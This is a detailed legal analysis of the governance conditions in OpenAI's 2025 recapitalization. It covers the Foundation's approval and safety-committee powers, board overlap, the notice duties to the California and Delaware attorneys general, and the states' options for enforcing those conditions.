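Suppose delaying a model for a month of testing would cost OpenAI Group $1 billion in sales. Directors of another public benefit corporation could weigh stockholders' losses against the danger of releasing the model sooner, but OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider those losses. They could still argue that the mission needs the money for computing power. OpenAI has made a similar argument, telling critics that its mission depended on staying competitive. The rule therefore removes one reason for an early release, but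 directors determined to release a model could probably justify it on other grounds.

The rule's force therefore depends on how they understand the mission. OpenAI Group must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to pursue that mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions" in a Financial Times interview that Not For Private Gain's organizers cited. The organizers took the Charter's promise to assist a rival as proof that the mission is to make sure artificial general intelligence is safe and benefits everyone, whether or not OpenAI builds it. They also noted that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate, and OpenAI did not put it there.

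Aguilar and Bracy pointed out that the certificate does not define "safety and security decisions." The term plainly covers deciding whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon. It may not cover lobbying against a safety law, and Not For Private Gain's organizers regretted that the rule did not expressly include such lobbying.

The lack of a definition matters most for a sale. If a bidder with weak safety practices offered a high price for OpenAI Group, the company's directors could treat the choice of owner as a safety issue and ignore the price. They could also treat the sale as a financial transaction, apply the ordinary balancing rule, and consider only the mission on the parts that dealt with safety. The wording of the safety rule somewhat supports the first reading, because it covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise" and is not limited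 to releases. No court has had to choose between the two readings.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Foundation can intervene through the Safety and Security Committee without replacing anyone on OpenAI Group's board. Under paragraph 11 of the California memorandum, the committee can halt a model's release even when the model falls within the risk limits that would otherwise allow it, so OpenAI Group cannot overcome a halt just by showing that it followed its own procedures.

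The committee also has a broader "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. Two documents that OpenAI has not published define this right: a written resolution of the nonprofit's board from 15 September 2024 and the contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The right must be consistent with the committee's practice before the recapitalization, which outsiders could not see either. However, OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract, any material amendments to it, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

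The best public evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from its chair, Kolter. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and had met no resistance when it exercised its authority. His testimony shows that the committee can slow a release, but not whether it could hold out against a company that badly wanted to go ahead. Not For Private Gain's organizers noted that the timing of the delays and the reasons for them were unknown.

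The organizers also found no public sign that the committee had dedicated staff, although its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, OpenAI Group must supply, without charge, the staff, technology and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs for the mission. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. A poorly staffed committee would suggest that the Foundation had not asked for enough help or that OpenAI Group had not kept its promise.

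The committee's veto allows it to stop OpenAI Group from releasing a model, but not to choose the chief executive, set prices or select a buyer for the company. The memorandum bars the committee's chair from OpenAI Group's board but not the committee's other members, which limits the committee's separation from OpenAI Group.

### Nearly the same people on both boards

The most serious objection to the October terms is that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation had the power to dismiss. Not For Private Gain's organizers wrote that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless". It would mostly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

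If the Foundation's eight directors act by simple majority, they need five votes to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, and at least four of those votes would have to come from people who also sit on OpenAI Group's board. These directors might vote to dismiss one troublesome colleague, but would be much less likely to dismiss a majority of the board for a strategy they had approved.

OpenAI's argument that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" has some merit. Shared directors know what the company is doing, while a separate Foundation board might learn about a problem only after OpenAI Group had decided how to handle it. But the states could have reduced that risk with less overlap by giving other Foundation directors the same access as observers that Kolter has. He attends OpenAI Group's meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything more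 they receive on safety.

The states answered the objection with three conditions. One required at least one more of the Foundation's directors to serve only on its board within a year of the recapitalization. Even with two such directors out of eight, a vote to dismiss OpenAI Group's board would need three votes from directors who sat on both boards. The California memorandum allowed OpenAI to move an existing director into this role rather than recruit someone new. Not For Private Gain's organizers wanted a new appointee with relevant expertise, because OpenAI had not chosen the existing directors with their new supervisory role in mind. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not named the second director by early September 2026.

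The second condition, annual training for directors who serve on both boards, may help them recognize a conflict of interest but does not remove it. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the company helps train the directors who supervise it.

The third condition is that most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's board decides whether a director meets the second requirement. Obsolete questioned the board's decisions at closing, when it had eight members. Altman could not qualify because he was an employee. The OpenAI Files, a project of two watchdog groups, had documented possible conflicts involving Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who each ran a business that bought from OpenAI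 or stood to gain from its success. If those three are also excluded, only four of the eight directors were independent, which is not a majority. After Summers left, it would have been three of seven.

A strict independence test would exclude people with business ties to OpenAI, but it would not settle the objection, because a director without such ties who sits on both boards would still have to supervise decisions he or she helped make. Obsolete reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the overlap was less of a problem because the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to the mission. They owe that duty when they vote on whether to dismiss a director or surrender the Class N stock, whatever other seat they hold, and the attorneys general can enforce it.

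## October 2025: which later transactions need consent or notice

Under paragraph 7 of the memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and the nonprofit, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval for six kinds of action, so the Foundation's directors can block any that would harm the mission. Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to any of four changes, which gives the attorney general time to examine them. No later transaction requires the attorney general's own consent.

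No paragraph gives the attorney general a determination to make, though paragraph 20 might suggest otherwise because it lets the office recover the costs of "reviewing, evaluating, and making the determination". Section 5919 of the California Corporations Code, part of a statute on nonprofit health facilities, has nearly the same wording. In that statute, the determination is whether to give the written consent that a nonprofit needs to sell a hospital. The negotiators probably borrowed the rule about costs without the power to refuse consent.

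If the attorney general could refuse a deal, OpenAI would have to justify it. Because OpenAI only has to give notice, a deal can go ahead unless the attorney general persuades OpenAI to change it or a court to stop it. Investors had good reason to prefer a notice requirement, because an attorney general with a veto could have blocked any sale of the company.

### Six acts that need the Foundation's approval

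Not For Private Gain located the approval right in Article IV of the certificate, and the California memorandum quotes much of the wording. OpenAI Group needs approval to:

1. amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines;
2. amend any provision of Article III of the certificate, which states the mission;
3. sign a binding agreement for, or complete, a deemed liquidation event or a sale of material assets;
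4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create or issue stock that votes on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B stock;
6. change the certificate or bylaws in a way that would disproportionately and adversely affect the Foundation's rights as holder of the Class N stock.

The third item, a deemed liquidation event, covers most ways of selling the company. It is a merger or sale that a company's charter treats as a winding-up, so that investors collect their money in an agreed order. OpenAI Group's certificate defines which transactions count. In the National Venture Capital Association's model charter, which many American startups adapt, the term covers a merger unless the company's existing stockholders keep a majority of the votes in the combined business. It also covers a sale or exclusive license of all or substantially all the assets. Under a similar definition, OpenAI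 Group would need approval to merge into a larger company, but not necessarily to absorb a smaller one.

The words "material assets" cover smaller deals than Delaware's voting rule does. Delaware law requires a stockholder vote only when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, and the courts read that narrowly. In *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International* (2004), the Court of Chancery let a newspaper company sell the Telegraph Group, roughly half of its business by value, without a vote. A sale of half of OpenAI Group would surely need the Foundation's approval. It is less clear how small a sale could be and still need approval, because the clause measures the assets against the company and its subsidiaries as a whole but sets no percentage.

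OpenAI Group must have the Foundation's approval before it signs a binding agreement. Its executives can still negotiate and exchange non-binding letters of intent, like the one Musk's group sent in February 2025. The Foundation can therefore refuse a deal before OpenAI Group is bound by a contract, when backing out could mean paying a fee or defending a lawsuit.

The exception in the fifth item covers authorizing more Class B stock and issuing it in acquisitions and similar transactions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, took this to mean that the company can issue Class B stock but cannot let its holders vote. The wording doesn't quite support that reading, because it exempts Class B stock from a rule about voting stock but leaves open whether Class B stock votes. The Foundation's sole power to appoint directors is better evidence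 that Class B holders do not elect them. Under the fifth item, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's approval to amend the certificate to give a vote on directors to shares that were issued without one.

OpenAI Group can make many important decisions without the Foundation's written approval, such as borrowing money, replacing its chief executive or signing a huge supply contract, unless the transaction also involves one of the six acts. It can also issue shares that carry no vote on directors. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this reduced the Foundation's stake from 26 to about 22.3 percent, if all of the money bought new shares. Paragraph 7 does not let the Foundation refuse this kind of dilution.

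The list also does not restrict sales by other stockholders. Unless another agreement prevented it, Microsoft, the employees and the remaining investors could all sell to one buyer without the Foundation's approval. Based on the stakes held when the recapitalization closed, that buyer would own 74 percent of OpenAI Group but have no right to appoint directors.

The Foundation's approval must be in writing, but paragraph 7 doesn't require the Foundation to publish it or to exclude directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board from the decision. Not For Private Gain's organizers wanted the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives in connection with a stock market listing. Without publication, outsiders might see that a deal had closed but be unable to check whether the Foundation had approved it beforehand.

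### Four changes that need notice

The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it consents to:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- any change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate;
- an amendment to the certificate that would remove the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise materially reduce the rights of the Class N stock;
- the relocation of either entity's headquarters outside California.

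The Foundation's consent triggers the duty to give notice. A buyer who accumulated most of the ordinary stock from other investors would not need that consent, so the Foundation could argue that it had no duty to give notice, even if the purchase counted as a change of control.

The headquarters rule has the same weakness, because relocation is not one of the six acts in paragraph 7. If OpenAI Group's board decided to move the company to Texas, it might not ask the Foundation to consent. California can rely on a separate promise in paragraph 1, where the Foundation agreed that both headquarters would stay in the state, subject to the directors' fiduciary duties and the Foundation's ability to advance the mission.

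The memorandum does not define "change of control." In business contracts, the phrase often refers to someone acquiring more than half of a company's voting stock. That test fits OpenAI Group badly because a holder of most of the ordinary stock still could not choose the board. A better test would be whether someone other than the Foundation gains the power to appoint most of the directors. A merger into another company or a transfer of the Class N stock would normally meet that test.

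The most important act that paragraph 19 does not name is the Foundation giving up its Class N stock. thezvi asked what would happen if Altman wanted the Foundation to do this. If the Foundation transferred the stock to a buyer, the buyer would gain the power to appoint the board, so the Foundation would have to give notice of a change of control. If it surrendered the stock for cancellation, the other stockholders would presumably elect the board instead. The Foundation could then argue that no particular person had gained control, and that it had acted on its own instead of consenting to someone else's act.

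That argument is weak. The Foundation must give notice before it agrees to an amendment removing its sole right to appoint directors, so it would make little sense not to require notice before it surrenders the stock that carries that right. A surrender would probably also require the company to amend its certificate, which would bring it within the third trigger. Still, the two sides could have avoided the question by naming surrender explicitly.

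### Where the two lists differ

| Act | Foundation's approval under paragraph 7 | 21 days' notice to California under paragraph 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the Corporate Governance Guidelines | Yes | No |
| Change the mission in Article III | Yes | Yes |
| Change another part of Article III, such as the mission-only safety rule | Yes | Not named |
| Carry out a deemed liquidation event | Yes | If it is a change of control |
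| Sell material assets | Yes | Only if it is a change of control |
| Issue more Class N stock | Yes | Only if it is a change of control or needs an amendment that materially reduces Class N rights |
| Create other stock that votes on electing directors | Yes, except for some Class B stock | Same as for Class N stock |
| Amend the certificate to reduce Class N rights | Yes, if the effect is adverse and disproportionate | Yes, if the reduction is material |
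| Amend the bylaws to reduce Class N rights | Yes, if the effect is adverse and disproportionate | Only if it is a change of control |
| Move a headquarters out of California | Not listed | Yes |
| Give up the Class N stock | The Foundation's board decides | Not named, but probably a change of control |
| Issue shares with no vote on directors | No | No |

The notice duty covers only changes to the mission and to Class N rights. Surprisingly, it omits the safety rule, the duty to weigh only the mission in safety decisions, which Not For Private Gain considered the most important concession the states obtained. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to repeal the rule, but a board could delete it without changing the mission or Class N rights. The attorney general would have good grounds to object to a repeal the office knew about, because the Foundation represented in paragraph 8 that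 the certificate contains the rule. However, the office would not be guaranteed 21 days' warning.

Sales of material assets could cause more trouble in practice. Suppose OpenAI Group sold its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), laboratories and data centers to a rival, then kept running ChatGPT on the rival's models. The Foundation would have to approve the sale. Because it would still appoint OpenAI Group's directors afterward, it could claim that control had not changed, even though the rival would own the technology the mission concerns. An attorney general would answer that selling the core of the business amounts to a change of control, and either position is possible because that term is undefined.

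California might also learn of such a sale through meetings with OpenAI. Senior OpenAI Group staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must use these meetings to give the office timely information about its operations. But quarterly meetings are a poor substitute for advance notice if the company can negotiate and sign a sale between meetings.

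The separate notice rules for the Safety and Security Committee are looser. The memorandum sets no deadline in days for reporting changes to the committee's authority, and OpenAI need only provide amendments to the committee's contract "promptly", which could mean after signing them. Paragraph 20's rules on complete notice and outside experts refer to paragraph 19, so they do not clearly apply to either kind of change.

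Commentators have tended to describe the notice duty as broader than it is. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reported that it covers any restriction of the nonprofit's governance rights, and Not For Private Gain applied it to any transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights over the company. The written summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast episode with Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's organizers, extended it to any change that might undermine the states' monitoring. These descriptions fit the duty's purpose, but a change to the bylaws or a contract could weaken the Foundation without meeting any of the four triggers.

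### When the clock starts

A notice counts as filed when the attorney general's office receives it during business hours. If it arrives after 5 p.m., or on a weekend or holiday, it counts as filed on the next business day. For example, a notice received at 6 p.m. on Friday 8 January 2027 would count as filed on Monday 11 January, and the 21 days would run to 1 February.

The notice must also include all the material facts the attorney general needs to evaluate it fully. If any are missing, the notice does not count as filed and the 21 days do not start. In the same example, if the Foundation had left out a side agreement promising jobs to several executives and supplied it on 20 January, the 21 days would run to 10 February. This rule discourages the Foundation from sending a one-page letter and waiting out the period.

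The attorney general can also ask for further information, which the Foundation must provide promptly. The memorandum does not pause the notice period for such a request. If the Foundation had already included every material fact, it could respond and still consent on the twenty-first day. If it had left one out, the request would show that the notice was never complete. The two sides therefore have reason to argue over whether a missing fact was material, and the memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court.

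The period ends when the Foundation consents, and OpenAI Group needs that consent before it signs a sale agreement. The attorney general should therefore hear about the deal while its terms are still negotiable. Obsolete said the purpose was to let both offices review a transaction before it closes. They could have considerably longer than 21 days to do so, since large deals often take months to close after signing.

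Even so, 21 days is short for a transaction of this size. Delaware's review of the recapitalization lasted 384 days, and California's health facilities statute gives the attorney general 90 days to decide on a hospital sale. A later deal might be simpler, and the offices now know the company well. But to respond before the Foundation consented, they would still have to judge the price, the buyer and the effect on the mission within three weeks.

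Paragraph 20 makes this easier by letting the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The office can hire them before a notice arrives, so it doesn't have to spend the first week looking for a bank to value the company. The Foundation must pay the actual, reasonable and direct costs of the review, including administrative costs, and the attorney general must try to avoid duplicating work.

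The Foundation is wealthy enough to afford even a very expensive review, but paragraph 20 applies only to transactions that require the 21-day notice. California's attorney general could still investigate a material asset sale that did not amount to a change of control, but could not use paragraph 20 to make the Foundation pay for the investigation.

### Delaware's notice

The Delaware statement has its own version of these rules. Not For Private Gain matched the notice duty to paragraph 17 and the rule on outside experts to paragraph 18. Delaware also requires notice 21 days before consent to changes of control, changes to the mission and reductions in Class N rights. It does not require notice of moving a headquarters out of California, which would affect jobs and tax revenue in California but have little effect on Delaware.

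The Delaware Department of Justice described its right as "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance". It did not list a right to approve those changes among the commitments Jennings obtained. Delaware, like California, is therefore entitled to notice before such changes, but the Foundation decides whether to make them.

The Foundation would have to notify both offices of a change of control. Sending both the same complete file on the same day would be sensible. If the Foundation sent Delaware's file first and California's a week later, it would have to wait for the later notice period to end before giving its consent.

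### California's charity statutes

The attorney general gave up no existing rights in the memorandum, so any notice or consent that state law already required would still apply. Two sections of the California Corporations Code look relevant:

- Section 5913 requires a nonprofit to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the attorney general waives the requirement in writing.
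- Section 6010 lets a nonprofit merge with another charity if it sends the attorney general the proposed merger agreement at least 20 days beforehand. To merge with an ordinary business, it needs the attorney general's prior written consent.

Neither section seems to apply to the Foundation, which is organized under Delaware law. Both belong to California's law on "public benefit corporations", which here means charities organized under California's nonprofit statute, not for-profit companies like OpenAI Group. The supervision statute that Bonta relied on, by contrast, expressly covers out-of-state nonprofits. The wording of sections 5913 and 6010 favors the Foundation, though an attorney general could argue that charitable property in the state deserves the same protection whoever holds it.

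The timing of the recapitalization is weak evidence that section 5913 did not apply. The nonprofit notified California on 10 and 13 October 2025 and closed on 28 October, 18 days after the first notice. If the section had applied, the nonprofit would have needed either two more days or a written waiver, so the dates are also consistent with a waiver.

Even if the two sections applied to the Foundation, they would fill few of the gaps in paragraph 19. They cover a charity's own assets and mergers, while most of the acts in paragraph 7 are decisions by OpenAI Group. Section 5913 would be useful if the Foundation sold nearly all its ordinary stock, which makes up most of its wealth. It would be less useful if the Foundation gave up only its Class N stock, which carries great power but is probably a tiny part of its assets by value.

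### Delaware's rules on mergers, asset sales and class votes

Delaware's corporation law has no general equivalent of California's notice rule for charities that sell their assets. But section 257 bars a charity without stock from merging into a stock corporation if the merger would cause it to lose or impair its charitable status. The Foundation therefore could not merge into OpenAI Group and cease to exist.

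OpenAI Group needs its board's approval for a merger, a sale of substantially all its assets or an amendment to its certificate. It usually also needs approval from the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock. The Foundation can influence the board vote through the directors it appoints, but its ordinary shares would not let it block the stockholder vote. If every share had one vote and the Foundation held 26 percent, the other holders could reach a majority with just over two thirds of their votes. If the Foundation held 22.3 percent, they would need about 64 percent. The Foundation can use its approval right and its power over the board to stop a merger the other investors want.

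Delaware law does not require the surviving company's stockholders to vote on a merger if the company's certificate and existing shares stay the same and it increases its common stock by no more than 20 percent. At the March 2026 valuation, 20 percent of the whole company would be about $170 billion of new stock. With this exception and the Class B exception in paragraph 7, OpenAI Group might be able to make a very large acquisition without a vote of its stockholders or the Foundation's written approval.

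An ordinary majority vote can also be enough for a Delaware company to stop being a public benefit corporation, because the state abolished a special two-thirds requirement in 2020. To give up that status, OpenAI Group would have to remove the public benefit from Article III, which would require the Foundation's approval and, as a change to the mission, 21 days' notice to both states.

Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, the holders of a class of stock can vote separately on an amendment that would adversely change that class's special rights, even if the certificate gives them no such vote. As the holder of the Class N stock, the Foundation could use this vote to oppose an amendment that was adverse but not "disproportionately" so, which the sixth item in paragraph 7 might not cover. If it voted for a material reduction in its rights, it would be consenting to the change and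 would have to notify the states first.

A company can avoid the statutory vote by merging into a shell company whose certificate omits the unwanted rights, because Delaware courts do not treat such a merger as an amendment. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that investors facing such a plan kept their class vote because their company's certificate expressly covered changes made through a merger. OpenAI Group's certificate similarly gives the Foundation an approval right over harmful changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", so the company cannot use a shell merger to remove the Class N stock's powers without the Foundation's agreement.

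## How the attorneys general could enforce the conditions

The Foundation's approval right protects the public only if its directors use it well. They could approve a bad sale, or fail to challenge a deal that OpenAI Group closed without asking them. A state that objected would then have to go to court.

In a Financial Times interview two days after the recapitalization, which Not For Private Gain quoted, Jennings described her office as "not shy to go into the courtroom" on the public's behalf. She and Bonta could sue over the conditions they had negotiated, or they could use the powers over charities they already had. A breach of the conditions would usually be easier to prove because they are more specific, but the older powers cover more kinds of misconduct and offer stronger remedies.

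### California's signed agreement

The California memorandum is a contract. The state agreed not to object to the recapitalization, and the nonprofit accepted the conditions in return. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed for the state, and Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company, signed for the nonprofit. Both confirmed that they had authority to bind the party they represented, so the nonprofit could hardly argue later that a company lawyer had no power to commit it.

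Both sides agreed in paragraph 24 of the California Attorney General's memorandum that the San Francisco Superior Court would resolve disputes under it, and they accepted that court's jurisdiction. California therefore does not have to argue about where it can sue a Delaware nonprofit over the conditions. The memorandum has no expiry date, and under paragraph 27 it ends only if both sides consent in writing, so a future board of the Foundation cannot cancel it alone.

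Bonta also "expressly reserves all rights and waives none" in paragraph 28 of the memorandum, and under paragraph 23 the memorandum does not determine either side's rights in any other transaction or lawsuit. California can therefore challenge a later sale under charity law even if the Foundation gave proper notice of it.

The Foundation also reserved its rights in paragraph 23. It could argue that a later sale is one of those other transactions and that the memorandum has no bearing on it. But courts usually avoid interpretations that make a clause pointless, and this one would leave much of paragraph 7 and all of paragraph 19 without effect, because they deal with later transactions.

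The memorandum is weaker than a court order. If Bonta had sued OpenAI and settled through a consent judgment, a judge could have punished a violation as contempt of court. Under the memorandum, California would have to file a lawsuit, prove a breach and obtain an order before it could ask a judge to punish anyone. It might not have time to complete those steps before a sale, because it would get only 21 days' notice.

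### Delaware's conditional statement

Jennings instead issued a "Statement of No Objection," whose title suggests a declaration of the state's own position. But the Delaware Department of Justice announced that she had "secured commitments from the company" as a condition of issuing it, which sounds more like a bargain.

The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) calls the outcome both a "settlement" and an "agreement". San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported that Bonta and Jennings had both signed agreements with OpenAI. These informal descriptions do not establish that OpenAI bound itself to Delaware by contract.

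If OpenAI signed the Delaware statement, or otherwise accepted its terms as binding, Jennings could sue for breach much as Bonta could. If it did not, a broken condition would mainly free her to object to the recapitalization. She might also argue, under promissory estoppel, that OpenAI cannot go back on promises it made to keep her out of court. Obsolete read both states' documents as making the non-objection depend on the conditions and reserving the right to go to court in a dispute. On that reading, Jennings could still object or go to court even if the statement is not a contract.

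The threat to withdraw a non-objection loses force over time. Investors have put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI Group since October 2025, and a judge would be reluctant to undo a completed recapitalization at the expense of people who bought shares in good faith. But neither attorney general promised to accept a new sale, so either could sue to stop one without first withdrawing a non-objection.

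Under paragraph 22, California's promise not to object depends on full disclosure by OpenAI and on the absence of any material change before closing that would have required OpenAI to update its information. Bonta also relied on a representation that the recapitalization was financially fair to the nonprofit.

These terms could matter if a state wanted to revisit the price. Aguilar and Bracy argued that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value, and that a court or regulator could require OpenAI to transfer more equity to it. Moelis analyzed the deal for Delaware, but its figures are not public, so their claim is hard to assess. California would have a much better case for more equity if it could show that OpenAI had withheld information about the company's value. Without such evidence, it would be objecting to a deal it had agreed not to oppose.

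### Gaps in the California text

Only the nonprofit and the attorney general are parties to the memorandum, although much of the work of complying falls to OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group could not easily have signed on 27 October, because OpenAI filed its certificate the next day, but the state could have required it to join afterward.

The Foundation's own rights partly fill this gap. Several conditions also have a legal basis outside the two states' documents, as the table shows.

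| Condition in the California memorandum | Who must carry it out | Other legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation directors serve the mission (paragraph 5) | The Foundation's directors | Delaware fiduciary law |
| The Foundation approves listed acts (paragraph 7) | OpenAI Group | The certificate |
| Safety decisions consider only the mission (paragraph 8) | OpenAI Group's directors | The certificate |
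| The safety committee has an approval right (paragraph 9) | OpenAI Group | Its contract with the Foundation |
| The Foundation receives staff and resources (paragraph 13) | OpenAI Group | Its contract with the Foundation |
| A second director serves only the Foundation (paragraph 14) | The Foundation | None known |
| OpenAI Group reports publicly every year (paragraph 17) | OpenAI Group | None known |
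| California receives 21 days' notice (paragraph 19) | The Foundation | None known |

If OpenAI Group completed a merger without the Foundation's approval, it would violate its certificate, and a Delaware court could set the merger aside. The Foundation would be the natural plaintiff, but if its directors refused to sue, an attorney general could sue them for failing to protect a charitable asset.

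OpenAI Group's annual report is harder to enforce because Delaware does not require public benefit corporations to publish one. But the Foundation can dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, so it could not credibly blame a missing report on the company's refusal to publish it. California could ask the court to order the Foundation to use its powers. A judge might not want to tell a charity which directors to dismiss, but could order the Foundation to obtain the report and let it decide how.

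No clause binds successors. If the Foundation merged into another charity, the surviving charity would normally inherit its contracts, including the memorandum. A company that bought OpenAI Group would not inherit the memorandum, because OpenAI Group was never a party to it. A buyer that merged with OpenAI Group would normally take on its contracts with the Foundation, including those concerning the safety committee. A buyer that purchased OpenAI Group's assets instead could usually choose which contracts to assume.

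A buyer would still take some legal risk. Under trust law, someone who acquires charitable property knowing that the seller is breaching its duty may have to return it. A buyer who knowingly helps directors breach their duties may also owe damages. The conditions are public, so a buyer of OpenAI Group or its Class N stock could not claim to be unaware of them. But these rules apply only to buyers who take part in a breach, so they would not require an honest buyer to keep a safety committee or put the mission first after a lawful sale.

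The memorandum also specifies no remedy for breach, such as a fine, an automatic transfer of shares or an agreement that a court should halt an offending deal. General contract law would apply, but damages would be of little use because no one could measure the state's financial loss from a missed notice. California would instead ask for an injunction, which forbids an act, or specific performance, which is an order to do what the contract requires.

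Courts order specific performance only when a promise is definite enough for them to tell whether someone has kept it. A promise to give twenty-one days' written notice is clearly definite enough. The promise in paragraph 12 to "continue to undertake measures" against risks to teenagers and others probably is not, because OpenAI could satisfy it with almost any measure.

Timing would also affect the remedy. Suppose the Foundation consented to a merger on 1 March 2027 without notifying California, and the companies planned to close on 1 September. If Bonta's office found out in April, it could ask a judge to delay the merger until the Foundation had sent a complete notice and the 21 days had passed. If the office found out only in October, notice would come too late to help, and the state would have to ask the court to break up the merged company. Judges rarely do that when a less drastic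 remedy is available.

OpenAI could also exploit the heading "Representations" above the numbered conditions. In contract law, a representation is usually a statement of fact, and a statement that was true when made does not become false because the facts later change. Paragraph 8 is especially vulnerable because it states only that the certificate "contains" the mission-only safety rule. If OpenAI Group deleted the rule in 2028, the Foundation could reply that the statement was accurate in 2025.

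The rest of the text favors California. The words "It is therefore agreed" come directly below the heading, and most of the conditions are worded as promises about the future. The Foundation "will provide" notice, for example, and its directors "shall" act in support of the mission. A court would probably enforce these as promises. Even on paragraph 8, California could argue that no party would bargain for a rule that the other side could delete the day after closing.

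### Powers that do not depend on the conditions

Jennings used her authority over charities a year before OpenAI accepted any conditions. In a 2024 letter to OpenAI, she asked to review the terms of any conversion before it closed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). She wrote that OpenAI's beneficiaries had an interest in keeping charitable assets from passing to private interests "without due consideration".

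California's supervision statute lets the attorney general order a charity, or people who deal with it, to produce records and answer questions under oath. He can sue over a breach of charitable trust, the misuse of property dedicated to a charitable purpose. He generally has ten years to bring a claim to recover such property, and he can make the defendants pay the state's legal costs if he wins. The ten-year period is useful when a sale looks acceptable at first, because evidence of a side deal or a false valuation may take years to emerge.

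Delaware's attorney general can also subpoena witnesses and documents, and can sue a charity's directors in the Court of Chancery for breaching their duties. In the autumn of 2026, Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026), and California sued the company over safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

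A state could also try to remove the Foundation's directors. California's nonprofit law lets the attorney general seek removal for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, but that provision, like the notice rule in section 5913, covers charities organized under California law. Courts generally leave disputes about who runs a corporation to the state that chartered it, so Delaware would be the more natural place to seek removal.

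The Court of Chancery has filled a charity's entire board before. Howard Hughes was the only trustee of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a Delaware charity that owned the defense contractor Hughes Aircraft, and he died in 1976 without a clear successor. Delaware's attorney general went to court, and in 1984 the court appointed eight trustees, who sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors the following year. That board was empty, however, and dismissing the Foundation's sitting directors would require proof of serious wrongdoing.

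Delaware's most drastic power is to revoke a corporation's charter. Under title 8, section 284 of the state code, the Court of Chancery can do this at the attorney general's request for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of the corporation's powers, then appoint a receiver to wind up its affairs. The section applies to any Delaware corporation, so Jennings could use it against OpenAI Group as well as the Foundation. Her charity powers reach OpenAI Group mainly through the Foundation's board.

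Revoking the Foundation's charter could defeat the purpose of the conditions. A court would have to decide which charity or government body received the Class N stock. The new holder might be more independent than the present board, which is partly why Weissman had wanted the states to dissolve the nonprofit, but it might also know nothing about AI. Delaware courts reserve forfeiture for serious and sustained abuse, so the power to seek it is more useful as a threat than as a response to one late notice.

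Fiduciary law gives the states a less extreme way to influence OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain argued that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors appointed or kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Bonta and Jennings had taken a similar position in their September 2025 letter. They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that this would be "enforced by our respective offices".

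These theories would cover conduct not mentioned in the memorandum, but they would be difficult to prove. A state could prove a missed deadline from the date on a letter, but to show that the safety committee failed in its duty, it would need the committee's internal records and probably expert evidence about the model.

### Stopping a sale the board has approved

If the Foundation gave both states proper notice and then consented to sell control of OpenAI Group, a state challenging the sale in court would have to show more than that it was a mistake. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted honestly, with adequate information and in the corporation's interests. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court extended similar respect to directors of charities, writing that courts cannot second-guess the wisdom of their facially valid decisions.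 Delaware's attorney general had challenged a stock deal between a family foundation and a company linked to the same family, and he lost.

California would face much the same standard, because paragraph 5 of the memorandum applies Delaware law to the directors' duties of loyalty and care. Suing in San Francisco would therefore not obviously give the state an easier test.

A state would have to overcome the presumption or find a claim that it does not apply to. The table lists the most likely grounds.

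| Ground | What the state would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Defective notice | The Foundation consented too early or left out a material fact | Delay until the notice period has run |
| Conflict of interest | Directors had competing loyalties or stood to gain personally | Directors must prove that the deal was fair |
| Carelessness | Directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves | Delay while they study the deal properly |
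| Departure from the mission | The sale would abandon the Foundation's purpose | A ban on the sale |

A conflict of interest is probably the most promising ground because the boards overlap. If, for example, OpenAI Group offered the Foundation $20 billion to cancel its Class N stock, the directors who served on both boards would be negotiating with themselves. In such cases, Delaware courts can apply a test called entire fairness, which requires directors to prove that both the price and the process were fair. The state would no longer have to show that the board's decision was irrational.

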